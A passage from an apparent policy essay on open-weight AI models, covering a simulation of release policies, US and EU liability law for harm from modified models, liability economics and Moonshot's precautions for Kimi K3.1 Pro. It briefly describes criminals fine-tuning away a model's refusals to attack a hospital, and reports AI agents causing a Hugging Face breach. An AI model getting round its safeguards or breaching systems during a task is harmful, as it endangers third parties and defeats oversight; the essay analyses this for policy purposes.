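| Minimally restricted open weights | 6.8% | 10.6% |

Controlled access won at only 7.7% of the points with the narrower ranges, but at 32.3% with the wider ones. The share rose because Commey considered more extreme inputs, not because of any new evidence. For example, the wider ranges include more severe misuse and cases in which openness brings no extra benefit, both of which favour keeping control of the model. In the main ranges, controlled access won at 2.5% of the points in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and at 38.2% in the highest.

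The shares are not probabilities, because the simulation gives every combination of inputs the same weight, however realistic it is. Turning the shares into probabilities would require an estimate of how likely each combination is, and nobody has the data to make one.

At the central values that Commey chose, the winner was in fact defender-first release, with a score of −1.067 against −1.112 for safeguarded open weights. Controlled access scored −1.459 and minimally restricted weights −1.955. The first two are so close that a small change in the inputs could reverse them. Defender-first release also depends on defenders acting quickly. If they put protection in place at rate μ, attackers find a substitute at rate λ and the early period lasts τ years, the chance that defenders finish before attackers get the model is

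μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

This is about 72% with the central values (μ = 2.5, λ = 0.95 and the best early period of 1.72 years). A one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time if defenders are slow and attackers are fast (μ = 0.5 and λ = 4).

Commey uses a fixed discount rate of 0.35 a year, so harm or benefit ten years away counts for only 3% of the same amount today. People can keep copies of a model for that long, and a lower rate would give those later years more weight. Commey acknowledges that he did not vary the rate.

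The simulation also can't measure the gap, because it ranks policies only by their value to society. It leaves out the developer's profit and χ, although the same article defines both. A researcher who added them could count how often the best policy for the developer differs from the best one for society, and measure how much is lost when they differ. That would require figures for the profit from each policy, which companies seldom publish.

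### What remains unmeasured

Commey names six quantities that his model needs and that remain unmeasured:

1. How long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route, including theft.
2. How long different defenders take to get a substitute that they may legally use, and what it costs them.
3. How long it takes to turn access to a model into tested protection that is actually in use.
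4. How many attackers can act only because a model is easy to download, and how much harm they do.
5. How much extra defensive work comes from letting more people take part, and how the cost of turning a model's abilities into an attack compares with the cost of turning them into protection.
6. How often a hosting company's safeguards block legitimate defensive work, how long it takes to get an exception, and whether defenders can keep sensitive records to themselves.

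The measured delay between closed and open models does not supply the first two. AISI's estimate of four to seven months covers only the time until an open model of similar ability became available. An attacker may have stolen or bought access earlier, and a hospital may need another year to start using the open model. In the simulation, the average wait for a substitute is 1.05 years for sophisticated attackers and 1.43 years for defenders, but these are assumptions too.

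The fourth quantity matters most for marginal harm, but it is probably the hardest to measure because researchers would have to work backwards from victims and arrests. The sixth should be much easier. To make the comparison that was missing after the Hugging Face break-in, a researcher could give the same attack records to several hosted models and an open one, and record how often each model refused and how long each analysis took.

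Even with complete answers to the six questions, which concern harm and defence, an estimate of the size of the gap would still need the money value of the harm, the other uncaptured benefits and χ. Courts could eventually provide evidence about χ, but only after victims had brought enough cases to show a pattern.

Governments and developers have to make decisions before then. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting early can lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm. Open weights make waiting riskier, because a release cannot be reversed when new evidence arrives. Later evidence can still improve the next decision, and Commey proposes that developers and researchers keep records for this purpose from the start. The records would show who received a model, how soon they had protection in place,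 when substitutes appeared and how much it cost to remove the safeguards.

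## What present law makes the developer pay for modified models

Courts have had little chance to decide what a developer owes when someone modifies its published weights and harms a third party. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) found surprisingly few verifiable cases of modified models causing concrete harm, possibly because causation is hard to prove. The best guide to χ is therefore the general law, applied to a hypothetical case.

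A criminal downloads an open model, trains it further to remove its refusals, and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. A patient misses urgent treatment and suffers a permanent injury. The police never find the criminal, so the patient sues the company that published the weights.

Tort law in the United States is mostly state law, so the result could vary by state. Ramakrishnan concludes that negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today. Courts have generally refused to apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities to those who sell or distribute a dangerous item rather than use it. In a 1985 handgun case, for example, Oregon's Supreme Court held that the danger must lie in the activity itself and not in improper use. The patient must therefore prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it was careless, and that its carelessness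 caused her injury.

### Whether the developer owes a duty of care

American courts often follow the Restatements, which are summaries of the common law written by the judges, lawyers and scholars of the American Law Institute. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily owes a duty of reasonable care. The patient's injury is bodily, so she starts in a fairly strong position.

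Victims of more common harms probably have no negligence claim against the developer. Negligence law protects people from purely financial or emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, as Ramakrishnan explains. A pensioner who falls for an AI-written scam has lost only money, and a woman whose face appears in a fake sexual image may have suffered only distress. Both may have good claims against the person who harmed them, but if they have no negligence claim against the developer, it pays almost nothing for these harms, however careless it was.

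Even when someone has been physically injured, a judge can rule that a whole class of defendants owes no duty of care. Car dealers, for example, have no duty to check that their customers hold a driving licence. In 2023, California's Supreme Court ruled that employers owed no duty to family members who caught COVID-19 from workers, partly because of how such liability would affect the community. Ramakrishnan expects judges to need this power in some AI cases to avoid suppressing useful models.

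Courts are stricter about extremely dangerous things. In 2008, Florida's Supreme Court held that a laboratory that kept anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill. Ramakrishnan relies on this case to argue that developers can be liable for failing to protect secret weights from theft. The case fits published weights less well, because the developer gives them away on purpose and most people who take them do nothing wrong. A court might treat an ordinary open model as it would a car, and treat a model that can design pathogens as it would anthrax. It is hard to predict how a court would treat a model that is good at hacking.

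### The criminal's act

The developer's argument that the criminal caused the injury is not a complete defence. Under the older *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a crime does not relieve a defendant of liability if the likelihood of that crime is part of what made the defendant's conduct careless. For instance, a landlord who ignores a broken lock can't escape liability just because a burglar chose to come in.

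The patient could probably show that the developer foresaw the misuse, because many developers test for it, as OpenAI did with its gpt-oss models. Such a test is evidence both that the developer took care and that it knew of the danger. Ramakrishnan worries that the prospect of lawsuits will discourage developers from investigating such risks.

The criminal's share of the fault can also reduce what the developer pays. Suppose a jury values the patient's medical bills and lost earnings at $1m and her suffering at another $1m, and assigns the developer 10% of the fault. In a state where each defendant pays only its own share, the developer owes $200,000. In California, a defendant can owe all of the economic loss but only its own share of the damages for suffering, so the developer could owe $1.1m.

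### Whether base models should carry any liability

Some people in the industry think the developer of a general-purpose model should owe nothing in a case like this. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain, argued in June 2024 that only "specific implementations of technologies designed to meet particular customer needs" should lead to liability. He compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. On this view, the patient should be able to sue whoever built the hacking tool, but not the developer of the model inside it.

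Ramakrishnan calls a complete exemption indefensible as a reading of the law and as policy. Existing law imposes a general duty of care with no exception for base models. But he accepts part of Ng's concern. A general-purpose model has so many possible uses that its developer can't foresee or insure against all of them, so he thinks courts may have to limit the duty. He leaves open where the limits should be.

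The motor comparison works best when the developer could have done nothing about the misuse. Nobody can build a motor that turns a blender but can't be used in a bomb. A model's developer has more options, such as filtering the training data, as Moonshot did. Hacker and Holweg make the related argument in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that a developer can usually add safeguards at the source more cheaply than a thousand companies can later. This argument is weaker for precautions that also make the model less useful to defenders.

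### Component parts

California's Supreme Court set another limit in *O'Neil v. Crane Co.* (2012). Crane made valves for Navy ships, and the Navy used them with asbestos parts from other companies. A man who served on one of the ships later died of a cancer that asbestos causes. The court held that Crane was not liable, in negligence or strict liability, for harm from the other companies' products. A manufacturer can still be liable if its own product contributed substantially to the harm or it played a substantial part in creating the dangerous combination.

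A developer could argue that its weights were a harmless component and that the modification caused the damage. The strength of this argument depends on what the modification added. The criminal in the hypothetical case only removed the model's refusals, so the ability to attack a hospital was already in the published weights, and the developer's product contributed substantially to the harm. If the criminal had instead taken a model that was poor at hacking and trained it on thousands of attacks, the developer would look much more like Crane.

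Many real cases would fall in between. Williams and colleagues cite research on ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Most of these methods raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A court might then have to decide how much of a model's hacking ability came from the developer and how much from the modifier.

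The developer is also less likely to be held liable when the modifier is a legitimate organisation. Ramakrishnan imagines a university that carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient gets the wrong diagnosis as a result. He doubts that any court would hold the original developer strictly liable unless the developer had reason to think the university would be careless. He also notes that the *O'Neil* court doubted whether manufacturers could insure against the dangers of every product that somebody might combine with theirs.

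### Proof that the model made the difference

Even if the patient shows that the developer was careless, she must also show that the criminal used this particular model, which is hard because the developer has no logs from a private copy. Ramakrishnan points out that developers benefit from this requirement when they choose the riskier form of release, because publishing the weights makes it harder for victims to prove their case. In a negligence case, a court can at least count an unjustified decision to publish against the developer.

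The developer can also argue that the criminal would otherwise have used somebody else's open model. In the earlier example of two developers publishing a week apart, both could argue this about almost every attack. A court might be unsympathetic, since a shop that sold a gun illegally could make the same argument about the shop next door. But if close substitutes exist, the argument could make the case harder for the plaintiff to win.

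The patient must then show that the developer's wrongdoing caused her injury. Suppose the developer carelessly skipped filtering that would have halved the harm in the invented example. If nothing distinguishes one victim from another, filtering had a 50% chance of preventing each injury. Civil courts ordinarily require a probability above 50%, so every victim loses and the developer pays nothing. If filtering would have prevented 60% of the harm, every victim could win, and the developer would then pay for all of the harm, including the 40% that filtering would not have prevented.

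Weil regards the requirement to prove that carelessness caused the harm as a reason to prefer strict liability. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax this requirement when the defendant was clearly careless. In a 1962 case, a ship's captain did not go back for a crewman who had fallen overboard and was last seen more than five hours earlier. Nobody could show that a search would have saved him, but an appeals court still ordered full damages. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), another appeals court held that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and such an accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it.

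These rulings would help the patient more in showing the effect of skipping the filtering than in identifying the model, because the defendant was known in both cases. The closest precedent for an unknown source is *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), which concerned DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who had taken it. The daughters could not tell which company had made their mothers' pills, so California's Supreme Court let them recover from manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. A court would have to stretch this rule to cover AI. The companies sold essentially the same drug, whereas open models differ in ability, and download counts are weak evidence of which model a hacker would choose.

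### When products liability applies

Products liability might not require the patient to prove carelessness, but it applies only if a model is a product and the developer distributes it commercially.

American courts have not agreed on whether software is a product. In 2025, a federal trial court in Florida decided that Character.AI's chatbot was a product, and the parties later settled the case. A Missouri appeals court reached the same conclusion about Lyft's ride-hailing app. A California trial court refused to treat social media platforms as products but let negligence claims against them continue.

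A free download can still count as commercial distribution. Section 20(b) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* includes people who provide products to promote "some other commercial activity", which could cover Nvidia's chip sales and Alibaba's hosting business. Ramakrishnan considers it arguable, though not entirely clear, that a release with such a motive is a commercial distribution. If a university published the same weights purely for research, products liability would almost certainly not apply, although negligence still could.

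The developers with the clearest business reasons for publishing therefore face the widest legal exposure. This improves incentives somewhat, because those companies also have the most to gain from a harmful release. But motives are often mixed, and if a company says it publishes for the public good, a victim may have to prove otherwise.

The patient would also need to show a defect. Under California's standard jury instructions, once a claimant proves that a product's design was a substantial factor in causing harm, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This would help the patient because the developer knows more about the model than she does. It would also let the developer cite, in its defence, the benefits of release that it does not capture.

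Later modification could defeat the patient's claim. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for a defect the factory had created by substantially altering the machine. A developer could compare the model's refusals to that gate. The patient could answer that a safeguard anyone can remove for very little money was poorly designed, but New York's court, at least, did not require manufacturers to make safety features that were impossible to bypass.

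Ramakrishnan sees a further problem with extending products liability to non-commercial releases. Products liability usually applies to everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who put the model into a free app could become liable along with the developer.

### Licence terms

Developers often publish weights under a licence that disclaims responsibility for what users do. Williams and colleagues see disclaimers about modified models as a sign that developers worry about such claims. But a licence is an agreement between the developer and the person who downloads the model. The patient never agreed to it, so it does not stop her from suing.

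A licence can shift the developer's loss to the user afterwards. Meta's Llama licences, for example, require users to cover third-party claims against Meta that arise from their use of the model. This is valuable to Meta if the user is a large company, but worth almost nothing if the user is a criminal who has no money or whom nobody can find.

The developer might also argue that it took care because its licence bans criminal use. A court would probably give this little weight, since criminals ignore such bans and the developer can't enforce them against people it can't identify.

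### SB 1047 and the laws that followed

California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047 in August 2024, which would have made developers explicitly responsible for modified versions of their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill covered models that cost more than $100m to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on essential infrastructure causing at least $500m of damage.

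The duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm extended to derivative models. If somebody fine-tuned a covered model with less than 3 × 10²⁵ operations, or for less than $10m, the result was still a derivative. Somebody who exceeded both limits became the developer of a new covered model. Removing refusals costs far less than $10m, so the original developer would have remained responsible for models modified in this way.

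The bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care, as far as possible, to make the actions of their models and derivatives, and any resulting critical harm, traceable to them. This requirement directly addressed the tracing factor in χ. But the state's attorney general would have enforced the bill, so the hospital patient would not have gained a new claim of her own.

Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma argue in *Untangling AI Openness* that open-weight developers could not have met the bill's requirements for monitoring and control after release. This seems too strong for the final text, which required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled, but the argument is right about copies controlled by others. A developer would have had to do most of the work the bill required before release, and could not have known whether a court would later consider that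 work sufficient.

Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, even though smaller ones could be just as dangerous. In 2025, he signed a narrower law, Senate Bill 53, which requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1m per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties, with fines of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for later ones. Neither law gives an injured stranger a new right to compensation, and the fines under both are small next to the $200m gain in the invented example. A published safety plan could still help a victim prove carelessness if the developer did not follow it.

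Since 1 January 2026, California law has also barred anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach*, 2026). This would do little for the patient, because the developer would blame the criminal instead. Developers can also still dispute causation and foreseeability.

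### Bills and lawsuits in 2026

Several members of Congress want to make it easier to sue developers. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a federal products liability claim against AI developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has drafted a bill with a similar aim. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House.

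Other senators have discussed a general duty of care. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, adds that the draft would override state AI laws. The draft's effect on χ would depend on whether it also displaced ordinary state negligence claims. If it did, and victims could not sue under the federal duty, developers might pay less.

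Other proposals would protect developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would shield them from some lawsuits over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if they publish certain information about the model. It would not cover the attack on the hospital. None of these federal proposals appears to have become law by early December 2026.

The lawsuit closest to a claim over open weights is a class action against SpaceXAI and Stability AI. More plaintiffs joined it in July, according to Huo (2026), *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*. They say people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children. Stability AI has both published model weights and offered hosted tools. We would learn more about χ for open weights from a ruling on images that someone made with a private,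 modified copy.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face has also led to lawsuits. A legal nonprofit sued OpenAI in September, and OpenAI called the claim "completely without merit", according to Bot Mutiny. The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general filed another case in November. Tracing the model would be one of the hardest parts of the hospital patient's case, but these plaintiffs don't have to do it because OpenAI was running the models itself and had already identified one of them as the main cause.

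### Compensation in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). It also abolishes a €500 deductible on claims for property damage, which makes small claims more worthwhile. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, so models published earlier will probably stay under the old rules.

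Member states have to put the directive into national law by the same date. Nicolas (2026) writes in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that Germany's new rules will cover apps, software and AI systems from 9 December. Austria was late, and Januschewsky found on 4 December that its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament. Directives do not normally create duties between private parties until a country adopts them, so an Austrian victim may have to rely on the old law for a while.

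ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) notes that the directive covers injuries to people but not lost money, so it would not help most fraud victims. It does cover psychological harm if doctors recognise it as a medical condition, so it could help someone shown in a fake sexual image more than American negligence law would.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. Uploading such software to a public repository does not by itself count as placing it on the market, so volunteers and nonprofit research groups will usually be exempt. A company loses the exemption if it charges for the software, or supplies it in return for personal data that it uses for anything beyond improving the software's security or compatibility.

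The law is less clear when a company gives a model away to sell something else, so Europe has much the same uncertainty as section 20(b) creates in the United States. Some open-weight models might also fail to qualify as free and open-source software because their developers withhold the code or restrict commercial use. If another company builds an exempt model into a commercial product, that company, not the original developer, is liable for defects in the model.

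Even without the exemption, the hospital patient would have to show that the model was defective. A criminal's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if a defect also contributed to the harm. But a product is defective only if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses. According to the directive's preamble, those uses include misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances", such as a worker's lapse of attention. Deliberately attacking a hospital is very different from that, so a court could easily find no defect.

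Publishing the weights may also shorten the time a developer is responsible for updates. Januschewsky explains that a manufacturer can be liable for failing to provide security updates while it controls the software. A company that hosts its model has that control, but one that has published the weights does not control other people's copies and can therefore argue that its responsibility has ended.

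The AI Liability Directive, a separate proposal from 2022, would have made it easier to prove fault and causation, but the European Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules and centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough. The Socialist member Brando Benifei, interviewed that month in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), also argued for a new approach.

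### When a modifier becomes responsible in Europe

Hacker and Holweg argue that someone who substantially modifies a general-purpose model becomes its manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. They want the same test used to decide who becomes a "provider" under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI safety. A provider must document and test a model, among other duties, but the act does not itself entitle victims to compensation.

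One analysis identifies six ways to become a provider under the EU AI Act. For example, a company can become one by building a model into its own AI system, putting its brand on a high-risk system, or using a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose such as choosing job applicants. The act is unclear about whether someone who only fine-tunes a general-purpose model becomes a provider, but its preamble suggests that the modifier's duties should cover only the modification.

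The Commission's 2025 guidelines say, as a rough threshold, that a modifier becomes the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. Since fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, almost nobody who removes a model's refusals will reach the threshold. Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expects very few modifiers to be covered.

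Hacker and Holweg would also consider whether a change creates or increases risks. They give the example of a group that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech. If only the original developer has duties under the act, nobody has to assess the modified model, because the original developer may not know it exists. Zhang (2026) similarly argues in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning* that the law wrongly treats fine-tuning as ordinary use, when it can change what a model can do.

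Hacker and Holweg suggest dividing responsibility by testing the original model alongside the modified one. If the original behaves safely under standard conditions, they would generally hold the modifier responsible. Open weights make this comparison easy because anyone can keep a copy of the original. But the test could mislead a court in the hospital case. The original model would refuse to attack the hospital and so appear safe, even though it already had the ability to do so.

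Making modifiers liable also helps victims only if they can find a modifier who has the money to pay damages. A company that sells a fine-tuned model may be worth suing, but an anonymous user who uploads a version with the refusals removed probably isn't, and a criminal who made a modified copy for private use certainly isn't.

### The factors the law keeps low

The law mainly lowers the second factor in χ, the chance that a court holds the developer liable once somebody has traced the harm. Limits on claims for financial and emotional harm bring this chance close to zero for many frauds and fake images. The chance is higher for bodily injury, but a claimant still has to overcome arguments about duty, modification and causation.

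Tracing is difficult mainly for technical reasons, but the law leaves the victim to do it. California dropped SB 1047's attribution duty and did not include one in SB 53. Whether the developer can pay depends on its assets, and none of these laws requires it to hold money or insurance for harm its model might cause.

The table shows how much each factor matters in the invented example. It uses the more harmful release, which has an expected harm of $700m and a gain to the developer of $200m.

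| Chance of tracing the harm | Chance of liability once traced | Share of damages the developer can pay | χ | Expected payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 50% | 2% | $14m |
| 60% | 20% | 50% | 6% | $42m |
| 20% | 100% | 50% | 10% | $70m |
| 60% | 100% | 50% | 30% | $210m |

If liability were certain, the developer's expected payment would rise fivefold, to $70m, but the developer would still publish the model. It would withhold the model only if victims could also trace the harm much more often.

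## Which liability rule would make the developer take the harm into account

In the invented example, the developer would publish even if courts always held it liable, because victims could seldom trace the harm to its model. If they could, lawmakers would have to decide whether the developer or the user should pay, and whether payment should depend on fault. Economists have studied both questions for products such as guns and cars.

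### When users can pay and when they cannot

Hay and Spier (2005), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, model a competitive market for a dangerous product. The manufacturer spends x per unit on making the product safer, and the buyer spends y on using it carefully. The chance that a unit injures a third party is r(x, y), which falls as either of them spends more. An injury costs the victim d. If a buyer values a unit at P, and production has no other costs, the unit is worth

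P − r(x, y)d − x − y

to society.

Hay and Spier find that buyers alone should be liable if they can pay in full for the harm they cause others. A buyer who expects to pay for injuries will use the product carefully. He will also pay extra for safety features that save him more than they cost, so manufacturers will supply them even if the law doesn't require it. And he will buy the product only if it is worth more to him than its full cost, including the expected harm to others.

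This no longer holds if the buyer is judgment-proof, meaning that his assets, w, are less than the harm, d. Because he can lose only w, he takes too little care, undervalues safety features and buys too much. The remedy is residual liability, under which the buyer pays what he can and the manufacturer pays the rest, d − w. The manufacturer raises its price to cover this expected cost, so the price includes the expected harm that buyers could not pay for themselves. Buyers still take too little care, but the manufacturer now has the right incentive to make the product safe, and buyers purchase the right number of units.

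Hay and Spier prove that no other strict liability rule does better when manufacturers can always pay, buyers can see how safe a product is, and all buyers have the same wealth and the same tendency to cause harm. The model also leaves out legal costs and assumes that every victim receives compensation.

Existing law sometimes leads to a similar result. Under joint and several liability, a victim may collect the whole award from any one defendant, who can then recover part of it from the others. Weil says in the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* that most American states use this rule. The table compares four rules for a case with $10m of harm in which the user is 80% at fault and the developer 20%.

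| Rule | Developer's cost if the user has $10m | Developer's cost if the user has $4m | Victim's unpaid loss if the user has $4m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the user is liable | $0 | $0 | $6m |
| Residual liability | $0 | $6m | $0 |
| Joint and several liability | $2m | $6m | $0 |
| Each pays only its own share | $2m | $2m | $4m |

### Two distortions

Residual liability can be harmful when some buyers are more dangerous than others. Hay and Spier imagine a product that costs $10 to make. Of every 100 possible buyers, 99 value the product at $12.99 and harm nobody. The other values the product at $310.01 and causes $300 of harm. None of the 100 buyers can pay damages.

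If only buyers are liable, the price is $10 and all 100 buy. Under residual liability, the manufacturer expects to pay an average of $3 per unit, so it must charge $13. The 99 harmless buyers will not pay that, so they leave. The manufacturer then has to charge $310, which the dangerous buyer will pay, so the rule prevents none of the harm.

This example counts the dangerous buyer's $310.01 gain as a benefit to society. That may be reasonable for a careless driver, but it is hard to defend for a criminal, and Hay and Spier acknowledge that how to treat criminals' gains is debatable. Leaving out the dangerous buyer's gain narrowly reverses the result. When buyers alone are liable, the harmless buyers gain $296.01 and the victim loses $300, a net loss of $3.99. Under residual liability, the harmless buyers gain nothing and the victim is fully compensated, so everyone except the dangerous buyer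 breaks even.

Residual liability works better than making only buyers liable if dangerous buyers are more sensitive to price than harmless ones.

The other distortion arises when only some buyers can pay damages and the manufacturer can't tell which ones. The manufacturer must charge extra on units that go to buyers who cannot pay. A buyer who can pay does not want to pay this surcharge on top of his own damages, so in Hay and Spier's model he buys a different version without the surcharge. That version has to be so safe, and so expensive to make, that buyers who cannot pay damages don't want it. He therefore pays for extra safety that costs more than it is worth. Residual liability is still the better rule if enough buyers cannot pay damages.

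### Free downloads and anonymous users

In Hay and Spier's model, liability works by raising the price, which each buyer compares with what the product is worth to them. A free download has no price to raise, so the developer would have to pay for the harm from other income, such as hosting fees. It would also have no financial reason to consider the benefit to people who pay it nothing.

In the version of the invented example where the developer gains $200m, other people gain $400m that the developer doesn't collect, and the harm is $500m, full liability blocked a worthwhile release because the developer would have lost $300m. If the developer could collect just over $300m from the people who benefit, it could pay for all the harm and still profit.

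Charging for the download would not work well, because the first buyer could give copies to everyone else. The developer can charge for hosted access, since users need its machines for every request. Full liability may therefore push the developer towards hosting the model even when publishing the weights would do more good.

Free downloads also change the two distortions. If the developer withholds the weights, harmless users all lose access at once, along with the criminals, rather than leaving one by one as the price rises. And since everyone downloads the same file, a hospital's security team may have to accept a model that lacks useful knowledge because the developer was worried about how others would use it.

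Anonymity weakens users' liability much as poverty does. Hay and Spier note that their results would be similar if users had plenty of money but courts were unlikely to hold them responsible. A criminal who attacks a hospital with a private copy of a model expects to pay almost nothing, so residual liability would make the developer strictly liable for nearly all of the harm. A bank that carelessly lets an AI agent damage another company's systems is easy to identify and can pay, so the developer would owe nothing.

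Residual liability would therefore give developers a reason to know who their users are. They could ask people to register before downloading, or offer an unfiltered version to organisations they had checked and a filtered one to everyone else. This would help only until someone shared the unfiltered copy.

### When publishing is itself careless

If the user will never pay, lawmakers still have to choose between strict liability and negligence for the developer. Weil's case for strict liability relies on the difference between care level and activity level. In a 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan quotes, he argues that a court applying negligence looks for a precaution the developer failed to take. If a model causes harm that current science can neither predict nor prevent, the court will not find one, and the developer will pay nothing even if releasing the model was a bad idea.

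Suppose that filtering costs $20m and cuts a release's expected harm from $1.4bn to $700m. A court that looked only at precautions would clear a developer that filtered. The developer would then publish the model and make $180m after paying for the filtering. Society would lose $120m overall, even counting $400m of benefits to others. Under strict liability, the developer would withhold the model because it would expect to pay $700m in damages.

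Weil adds that negligence requires only established safety practices, so it gives developers little reason to look for new ones. Strict liability rewards any precaution that reduces harm, including those no court has considered. It also rewards waiting, and in the AXRP interview he says that a company unsure whether its system is safe should be willing to wait six months for better tools to examine it.

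Ramakrishnan accepts that courts ignore some choices about activity when they judge negligence. A truck driver who takes a longer route because it is prettier puts more pedestrians at risk, but few judges would let a jury find him negligent for that. Society tolerates ordinary driving, but Ramakrishnan argues that it does not similarly tolerate releasing a model that might do serious harm, and that a court can treat the release itself as careless.

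Ramakrishnan has precedents for this. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. In a 1951 English case, a judge wrote that people should not play cricket on a ground if playing there unavoidably creates a substantial risk. Ramakrishnan also looked for AI lawsuits in which a developer had argued that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. The developers had all said that they took reasonable precautions. He thinks that telling a jury the danger was unavoidable would invite punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish or deter).

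These precedents show that negligence law can cover a decision to publish, but not that courts will often apply it to releases of open weights. A drug that is too harmful for any patient differs from a model that helps most of its users. Judges can also rule that merely making a product is not negligent. The AI lawsuits that Ramakrishnan examined concern models' own behaviour, not crimes that people committed with published weights.

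Courts may be more willing to consider alternatives to full release than to decide that a developer should have released nothing. A victim could argue that the developer should have published a smaller model, offered the most capable version only as a hosted service, or given defenders early access. These look more like ordinary precautions, and a judge could weigh their benefits and drawbacks without deciding whether the model should exist.

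### The precautions Moonshot took with Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot's work on Kimi K3.1 Pro shows that care by the developer helps but has limits. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot found that the model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training continued. Moonshot traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks among the later exercises. Before release, it removed both but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

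Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, the core of many operating systems. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choosing. On this test, the cuts lowered the score from 90.5% to 81%.

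Kimi K3 had scored only 33%, so removing the material prevented only about a sixth of the increase in hacking ability. A court that looked only at precautions might view Moonshot favourably, because it identified a danger, reduced it and published the results. If the court also considered the decision to release the model, it would have to ask whether anyone should be able to download a model that solves 81% of these tasks.

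According to Maier, Moonshot says that open weights should not extend the limits of what AI can do in hacking, and that K3.1 Pro was still weaker than closed models released three months or more earlier. Moonshot also expects defenders to benefit, such as teams checking old code. The comparison with closed models is only partly reassuring, because the companies that host those models can look for attacks and close accounts. A better argument for low marginal harm is Constantin's report that DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, another open model, scored 85.7% by Moonshot's count.

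Moonshot's figures also show how differently the two rules would treat a developer that skipped such a precaution. If harm falls in proportion to the test score, which is a rough assumption, removing the material would prevent about 10.5% of attacks. Under strict liability, a developer that expected to pay $500m in damages would save about $52m by removing it.

A 10.5% chance that the missing precaution caused an injury is far below the 50% threshold that negligence usually requires, so a careless developer might pay nothing unless the court relaxed that threshold. This is a serious weakness of negligence for open weights, because many useful precautions probably reduce the danger by much less than half.

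Ramakrishnan suggests a law under which a developer could owe extra damages if it wrongfully caused a catastrophe after leaving out a precaution that a comparable developer had used and that might plausibly have prevented the catastrophe. The developer's officers and directors could also be personally liable. Under such a law, one company's published results would put pressure on others to match its precautions. Moonshot may have acted more out of concern for its reputation than fear of lawsuits, since it was already under pressure from the US government.

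K3.1 Pro also shows a problem with applying strict liability only to abnormally dangerous abilities. Ramakrishnan asks how a court would distinguish carrying out a whole cyberattack from finding flaws in sophisticated code or in simple code. Most of K3.1 Pro's hacking ability remained after Moonshot removed the security material, so much of it probably comes from general programming skill. A rule aimed at hacking could therefore cover almost every good programming model.

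### A company with too little money to pay

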